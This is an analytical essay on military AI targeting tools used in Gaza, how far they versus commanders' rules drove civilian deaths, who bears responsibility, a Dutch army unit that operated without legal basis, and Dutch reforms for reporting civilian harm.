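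Even on the military's highest count, more than half of the dead were civilians. The share may have risen later in the war. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) used data from the conflict monitor ACLED on deaths after Israel resumed its offensive in March 2025. These figures don't measure what AI contributed, because they include people shot by ground troops, like those in Rafah.

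### Whether fewer people would have died without AI

The killing of the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari shows why this is the hardest part of the dispute. Ynet's *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* reports that Israeli intelligence could not find Biari until Unit 8200 applied an AI audio tool to his intercepted communications. An air strike on 31 October 2023 killed him and about 50 other militants, and human rights organisations later reported more than 125 civilian deaths. The software had found the right man, and the strike might not have happened that day without it, but it also depended on commanders' willingness to accept so many civilian deaths.

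The same problem arises for the war as a whole, because the tempo rose, the rules loosened and the use of AI grew at the same time, in October 2023. According to the Arab Reform Initiative, The New York Times found that Israel raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept in a strike from 10 to 20, and allowed more than 100 in particular cases. Omar Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, in Articles of War's *Algorithms of War* (2024), infer from the scale of the deaths that Israel had not calibrated its AI tools to minimise civilian harm. That doesn't follow from the toll alone, since an accurate tool would also kill many civilians under a rule that let officers kill 20 bystanders to reach one junior militant. Shehabi and Lubin quote an intelligence source who said the army knew how many civilians it would kill in every home.

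A hypothetical example shows why both sides can sound right. Suppose a campaign would have killed 100 civilians without AI and under the old rules. AI then triples the number of strikes, and looser rules triple the deaths per strike. Either change alone would bring the total to 300, but together they bring it to 900. Removing AI or restoring the old rules would therefore save 600 people. Each side can attribute 600 deaths to the factor it blames, and this arithmetic gives no fair way to divide the deaths between the two.

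The example works only if the army could not have tripled its strikes without AI, which is the point in dispute. The 2014 campaign had older rules and no AI, the 2021 campaign had older rules and AI, and the 2023 campaign had looser rules and AI. There is no campaign with looser rules and no AI to compare them with. The strike rates suggest that AI alone did little to increase the pace in 2021, and The Jerusalem Post reported that Yoav credited the new methods with just 200 new targets in that campaign. But the campaign was too short to show whether AI could supply enough targets for a long one.

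The timing of the bombing in 2023 is another reason not to attribute too much of the civilian toll to Lavender. The army attacked 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 864 a day, compared with an average of about 370 a day from then until 10 November. So the bombing was most intense before the army gave its general approval to Lavender's lists, about two weeks into the war. Half of the targets in the first five days were reportedly "power targets", such as high-rise blocks, which the army attacked to shock the population. Finding such buildings does not require machine learning. However, the Gospel was already in use and may have helped to fill the target bank before the war.

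Even so, the air force seems to have been short of targets, as in earlier campaigns. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly criticised the military chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, for hitting only 1,500 targets in the first 48 hours. Halevi replied that he did not have 5,000 targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care. More targets would have allowed more bombing, but it was a politician who demanded them.

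Gould, who studies the whole kill chain, could best reply that technology and policy work as one system. An order to kill tens of thousands of junior militants in their homes would have little effect unless someone could identify them and find out when they were home. Doing that by hand would have taken far longer, and the army might have had to choose between slowing down and openly bombing without specific targets. On this view, AI made the policy feasible at that scale and may have encouraged commanders to adopt it.

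This is a good answer to the claim that AI made no difference because people gave the orders. Sylvia may be right to blame human choices alone, but a tool can increase the number of deaths without being to blame for any of them. The answer is strongest for the bombing of junior militants' homes, where the army used Lavender and Where's Daddy? together. It applies less to the first days of the war, and not at all to people shot by soldiers on the ground.

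Policy remains the better-supported cause. Commanders could have returned to a lower limit on civilian deaths at any time while using the same software, and this would have spared the people in each building where the limit ruled out a strike. If they had switched off the software but kept the orders, they might have bombed less, or bombed whole districts with even less care.

A complete strike log would narrow the uncertainty if it recorded who or what proposed each target, the limit on civilian deaths in force, and the expected and actual numbers of civilian deaths. Researchers could then compare AI-generated targets with others attacked under the same limit, and strikes before and after a change in the limit. Dated minutes of the decision to attack junior militants at home could also show whether commanders had already seen what Lavender could do when they made it.

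## Who answers for civilian harm, and what rules would change that

Commanders' orders may have raised the death toll in Gaza more than software did, but Gould argues that AI makes it harder to establish who is responsible when a strike hits the wrong person. She told Utrecht University that officers often blame the technology, the companies that develop it say they cannot control how armies use it, and governments often deny using it. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, Hoijtink also said on Dutch radio that armies delegate responsibility for civilian harm to the technology.

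These excuses contradict each other. If Israel's systems are merely tools for analysts, as its military maintains, an officer who approves a bad target cannot blame the machine. But officers talk to journalists, companies to their staff and customers, and ministries to parliament. As long as they all answer separately, none of them faces consequences for the contradiction.

The Israeli testimony only weakly supports the claim about officers. B. told Abraham that the machine "did it coldly" and that this made it easier, which suggests that he felt less responsible, not that he denied responsibility. The officer who added 1,200 people to the tracking system later treated that as his own decision.

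### Following one strike

Suppose an army bombs a house at night and kills a baker, his wife and their three children. Software had given the baker a high score because he was using a phone that once belonged to a cousin in an armed group. At least six parties contributed to the strike.

| Party | What it could have known | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Phone company that supplied the records | The cousin had given up the number months earlier | Marked the record as out of date |
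| Cloud company that stored them | Who the customer was, and which services it bought | Refused the contract, or insisted on inspections |
| Developer | How often the software confuses a phone's old and new users | Shown the age of the evidence beside each score |
| Analyst | The baker's name and score, and perhaps his recent calls | Listened to the calls and rejected the target |
| Commander | The error rate, the threshold and the time allowed per name | Required a second source or a higher score |
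| State | All of this, if it asked | Changed the rules, investigated, paid the relatives |

The phone company and the cloud company never saw the list of targets. The developer knew that the software made this kind of mistake, but not that it had made one about the baker. The analyst had the best chance of catching the mistake, but had perhaps 20 seconds to do it. Gould's account describes well how all of them can truthfully say they didn't know something important.

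It describes the commander less well. He knew roughly how often the list was wrong and decided how little time the analysts would spend on it, so he could foresee that the army would bomb some people by mistake. He could not have named the baker in advance, but that is a poor excuse. Responsibility in this example is shared, but most of it falls on the commander and the state.

Software could even make their part easier to trace. Downey cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who disagree with him and argue that AI makes human judgment more important in war, because somebody still has to decide what the software should maximise or minimise. Setting the threshold score is one such decision. A log can record who chose it and when, whereas an officer acting on a hunch may leave no record. The log helps the baker's relatives only if the army keeps it and someone outside the army can read it.

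### Missing law, missing information and missing enforcement

Military lawyers can reply to Gould that commanders and states remain responsible whatever tool they use. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions makes a state responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do in a war. It also obliges those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, and it contains no exception for software. Israel and the United States have not ratified the Protocol, but lawyers widely regard the duty to verify as customary law, which binds both countries anyway.

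The reply is right about states, but the law does have a gap for individuals. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, so an analyst who honestly believed the baker was a militant has probably committed no war crime. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent his subordinates' crimes, but only if a subordinate has committed one. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough to convict someone of unlawful attacks on civilians, and a similar rule would cover a commander who ignored a known error rate. AI may widen the gap by giving more officers a sincere reason for a false belief, but the gap existed before AI, since a lying informant has the same effect.

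For most survivors, the larger obstacle is a lack of information. The baker's relatives would have to show whose aircraft dropped the bomb, why the army chose the house and what the analyst saw, but the army holds all the evidence. Governments can withhold information even when no AI is involved, as the Dutch government did when it kept its role in the Hawija bombing from the public for four years.

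Enforcement can fail even when the facts are known. Israel's use of AI did not prevent the International Criminal Court from issuing arrest warrants for Netanyahu and his former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, in November 2024. But the charges mainly concern depriving Gaza's people of food and other necessities, which prosecutors can investigate without the file on any particular air strike. The court also has no police, so it depends on governments to make arrests.

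Downey argues that AI gives armies an alibi in two ways. An army can deny that it has automated killing by pointing to the human in the loop, a defence he calls a "convenient fallacy". It can also point to the software, which makes political choices look like calculations and wrongful deaths look like technical errors. Neither alibi has legal force, because commanders cannot transfer their duties to a program. Both may still work politically if a parliament debates whether an algorithm is accurate and never asks who raised the limit on civilian deaths.

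Downey weakens his case when he writes of AI's "agentic force" and says it cuts out human input. If AI drove the killing, officers who blamed it would be partly right. Gould's version is less open to this objection because she describes officers shifting responsibility, which they can do only if it was theirs first.

### A Dutch army unit that outran the law

Gould and her colleagues trace part of the problem to how armies acquire AI. They describe a military-industrial-commercial complex of armed forces, arms makers and commercial technology companies that develops and supplies AI. According to Marinescu, Gould told Follow the Money that these companies sell an idea of how to win wars, and that improving the kill chain seems to have become an end in itself.

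The best evidence on how this works inside an army comes from the Land Information Manoeuvre Centre, a Dutch unit that never chose a target. Gould and Hoijtink studied it with Martine Jaarsma and Jack Davies, using more than 400 emails, minutes and orders from December 2019 to March 2021 that the newspaper NRC had obtained through a freedom of information request. *Innovating Algorithmic Warfare* (Gould, Hoijtink and colleagues, 2023) describes these 1,600 pages as a rare view of officers and lawyers arguing over a project while it was under way.

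The army had set up an intelligence unit in December 2019 to practise gathering data on the live internet. Ministry lawyers objected, because Dutch privacy law bars the army from processing personal data in the Netherlands unless another state body formally asks for help and the army obtains an exemption. On 19 March 2020, a week after the first lockdown was announced, the commander of the armed forces ordered that the new centre be set up immediately to analyse the pandemic. By the following Monday it had 25 members, including everyone from the existing unit, and was based in the same barracks.

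The centre began with useful work, predicting which hospitals would run short of masks and respirators. Its commander also wanted to predict how citizens felt and behaved. Lawyers told him that the legal basis was "razor thin at best", and senior officers asked the lawyers to be more constructive. Staff then used personal contacts to get the national counterterrorism coordinator to request the centre's help, and started work before the ministry had approved the request. They still could not lawfully process people's posts, so they used Meltwater, a commercial marketing tool that measures the mood on social media and returns a summary.

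The centre sent weekly reports on disinformation to the police and other agencies, and followed anti-vaccination groups, Black Lives Matter and other protest movements. The ministry's policy department eventually refused the counterterrorism coordinator's request. In August 2020 officials told the centre to stop sending reports, but in October the army's commander approved money to make it permanent. The defence minister halted its work only after NRC exposed it on 16 November. The ministry's own lawyers later concluded that it had broken the law.

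Gould and her co-authors identify three habits that kept the centre going: an entrepreneurial dislike of bureaucracy, informal deals, and calling everything an experiment. The minister relied on the third after the centre was exposed, describing it to parliament as an "experimental environment", as if a trial needed less legal authority than a finished system. In December 2022, an independent commission agreed that the centre had lacked a legal basis, but suggested making the law more flexible to deal with threats that fall between war and peace.

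In this case the law was clear and the people who had to apply it knew roughly what was happening, yet enforcement failed for eight months. This suggests that a new rule may not be enough, though the safeguards partly worked, since officials withheld approval and a minister closed the centre. Gould and her co-authors see the commission's proposal as a victory for the thinking behind the centre. That may be too pessimistic, because a narrow legal mandate with a supervisor could be safer than a ban that officers evade.

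Their claim that such habits will weaken accountability for lethal targeting is an extrapolation. The army did intend to use these skills later in combat, but nobody in the documents was choosing whom to kill, and army lawyers might resist harder if someone were.

### Suppliers that cannot say where their product will go

In a 2024 chapter on Dutch drone swarms, Gould, Arentze and Hoijtink followed a project closer to the battlefield. In 2019 the Dutch defence ministry brought an army robotics unit together with the research institute TNO and two companies, Milrem Robotics and Tective, to develop swarms of autonomous drones that would accompany an unmanned ground vehicle. According to a summary by Intimacies of Remote Warfare, some of the start-ups did not want to work on lethal weapons, and the ministry assured them that the technology had other uses and that full autonomy was not planned.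 One entrepreneur said he didn't want his drones to carry weapons but, when asked, said he was not entirely sure he could prevent it.

Avalor AI, a company that emerged from the project, later signed a contract to combine its software with Ukrainian drones. Its founder had said in 2022 that the swarms had trained only in simulations, for lack of data from real combat. The three scholars titled a 2025 essay "Oorlog als proeftuin voor militaire AI" ("War as a testing ground for military AI"). A product that has been used in the war in Ukraine attracts more buyers, so its maker gains from the fighting even if the product does little for Ukraine.

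Some of this criticism is weaker than it seems. Ukraine is defending itself against an invasion, and a Dutch company that helps it has no obvious reason to be ashamed. Weapons makers have always wanted proof from real wars. According to *‘Prototype warfare’* (Hoijtink, 2022), the newer development is that Western militaries have deliberately adopted experimental development and deployment as a method. If an army fields software while still finding out how it fails, civilians near the target bear some of the risk. The entrepreneur's uncertainty is also a problem, because a supplier that has not settled the permitted uses in a contract will find it hard to object later to how its product is used.

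Gould says that companies withdraw only temporarily under public pressure, and that another company then steps in or the work continues under other contracts. Her example is Microsoft, which said in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. In August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud, partly in the Netherlands. Microsoft then reviewed its business records, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

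The evidence supports most of Gould's claim. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had quickly moved the data and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft kept other contracts with the Israeli military. The word "temporarily" is less well supported, because Marinescu's account of her interview gives no evidence that Microsoft restored the services. The episode also weakens the companies' defence that they have no control, because Microsoft learned enough from its own records to act, though only after journalists had told it where to look.

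The AI company Anthropic is a counter-example. It sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply-chain risk. A company that tries to control how its product is used may therefore lose the customer, which is a reason to set the limits by law, so that they also bind its competitors.

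### What the Dutch talks changed

Gould's greatest practical influence has been on the disclosure of civilian harm, through talks with the Dutch defence ministry after the revelations about Hawija. Utrecht University credits Gould with leading the outside group in those talks until 2024, but according to PAX's *The Netherlands offers apologies and compensation to the families of the victims*, PAX led it from 2020 to 2025. The group gave the ministry ten recommendations in 2021.

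The minister, Kajsa Ollongren, responded in April 2022 with a plan, published by the Dutch Ministry of Defence as *Nederlandse deelname aan vredesmissies* (2022). When the government tells parliament about a new mission under Article 100 of the constitution, it must now describe the risk to civilians, the arrangements for investigation and compensation, and how much it expects to disclose about its use of weapons. Ollongren refused to state in advance how many civilian deaths the Netherlands would accept, calling that a military judgment about each target.

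The group asked for much more in Airwars' *Roadmap Phase 2 Recommendations* (2024). Its 16 proposals include:

- monthly figures on weapons used, by place and type;
- a unit, deployed with the troops, that tracks and investigates civilian harm;
- minimum standards that a coalition must meet before the Netherlands joins it;
- a fund for payments that do not admit liability.

According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, Gould's programme prioritised the tracking unit, a wider definition of civilian harm, and telling parliament about the risks of every military contribution, including those outside Article 100. None of the 16 proposals mentions AI. But the tracking unit would give each incident a reference number and record standard data on it, and the ministry could easily add the software's score, the threshold and the time the analyst spent.

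The most visible result is a reporting centre that the Dutch Ministry of Defence opened on 30 December 2024. Civilians and organisations can use it to report deaths, injuries and serious damage that they believe Dutch forces caused, according to the ministry's *Portal to report suspected civilian harm open* (2024). The centre accepts past cases and serves as the ministry's central register. The ministry has since completed preliminary investigations of 61 reports from Airwars and promised to publish on such reports at least once a year, according to PAX's *Dutch apologies are an important step for Hawija residents*. Airwars found the process very transparent and constructive.

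The ministry's handling of a second strike, in Mosul, better shows what has changed. In March 2026 it acknowledged that a Dutch air strike on a university building in March 2016, based on American intelligence, had killed seven civilians. It apologised, published a detailed report and offered compensation to the next of kin, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm*. Hawija's survivors have had no such offer. Journalists had uncovered the Mosul case in 2023, before the reporting centre existed, but the ministry investigated it under procedures that grew out of the talks. The acknowledgement still came three years after the journalists' discovery and ten years after the strike.

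These reforms would help with AI only up to a point. A survivor can report a destroyed house but cannot know whether software proposed it as a target, and the ministry may not know either. Dutch pilots relied on American intelligence in both Hawija and Mosul. If American analysts had used a program like Maven, the Dutch might have bombed targets it recommended without being told. The proposed coalition standards cover information sharing, so they could require allies to disclose the use of such programs, but a small ally has limited power to insist. A Dutch reporting centre also cannot help families in Gaza.

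### Voluntary principles and the UN talks

The Netherlands also hosted the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. Israel attended but did not sign the summit's non-binding call to action. No title in Utrecht University's list of Gould's publications mentions REAIM, and it would be wrong to credit her with a position on it. Her research does suggest, however, that a principle with no penalty is unlikely to stop an army at war. The Dutch centre's commanders carried on for months in breach of a binding law and against their own lawyers' advice.

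Other scholars have made related criticisms. Marta Bo of the Asser Institute and Jessica Dorsey of Utrecht University warned of a silent revolution in how armies make decisions, according to the Asser Institute's *Scholars warn for silent revolution in warfare driven by AI-powered decision systems* (2025). Klaudia Klonowska, who wrote a dissertation on military experiments with AI, said in the University of Amsterdam's *AI's mistakes in warfare* (2026) that "we have already accepted AI's flaws without realising it".

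There is still a reasonable case for voluntary principles. Governments can agree on them quickly, and REAIM deals with military AI in general, including decision-support systems. A ministry's lawyers can also cite them before any law exists. *Keeping Our Humanity* (Dorsey, 2026) examines how protecting civilians has become central to the legitimacy of military operations. A government that cares about its legitimacy has some reason to follow principles that no court can enforce, though that reason is weakest during the wars in which civilians most need protection.

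Keeping a human in the loop is worthwhile because a named person can refuse a target and be held responsible for approving one. By Gould's argument, requiring this is not enough, because an army can comply by having someone approve targets without properly checking them. Provan (2025), in *Militarising Artificial Intelligence*, adds that analysts often cannot see how a system reached its recommendation, so even an analyst with plenty of time may be unable to check it. The requirement would be more meaningful if it specified what evidence the person must see and protected people who refuse to approve a target.

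Governments are also discussing rules for autonomous weapons in a UN group of governmental experts. Provan defines these as weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without human intervention. Lavender and the Gospel recommend targets to people, so they would fall outside that definition even if those people do very little.

The experts could still widen the scope. If they do not, a strict rule on autonomous weapons might make decision-support systems more attractive, because an army could avoid the rule by having an officer approve each attack. To prevent this, the rules would have to specify what the officer must check and require the army to keep a record that an independent investigator can obtain.
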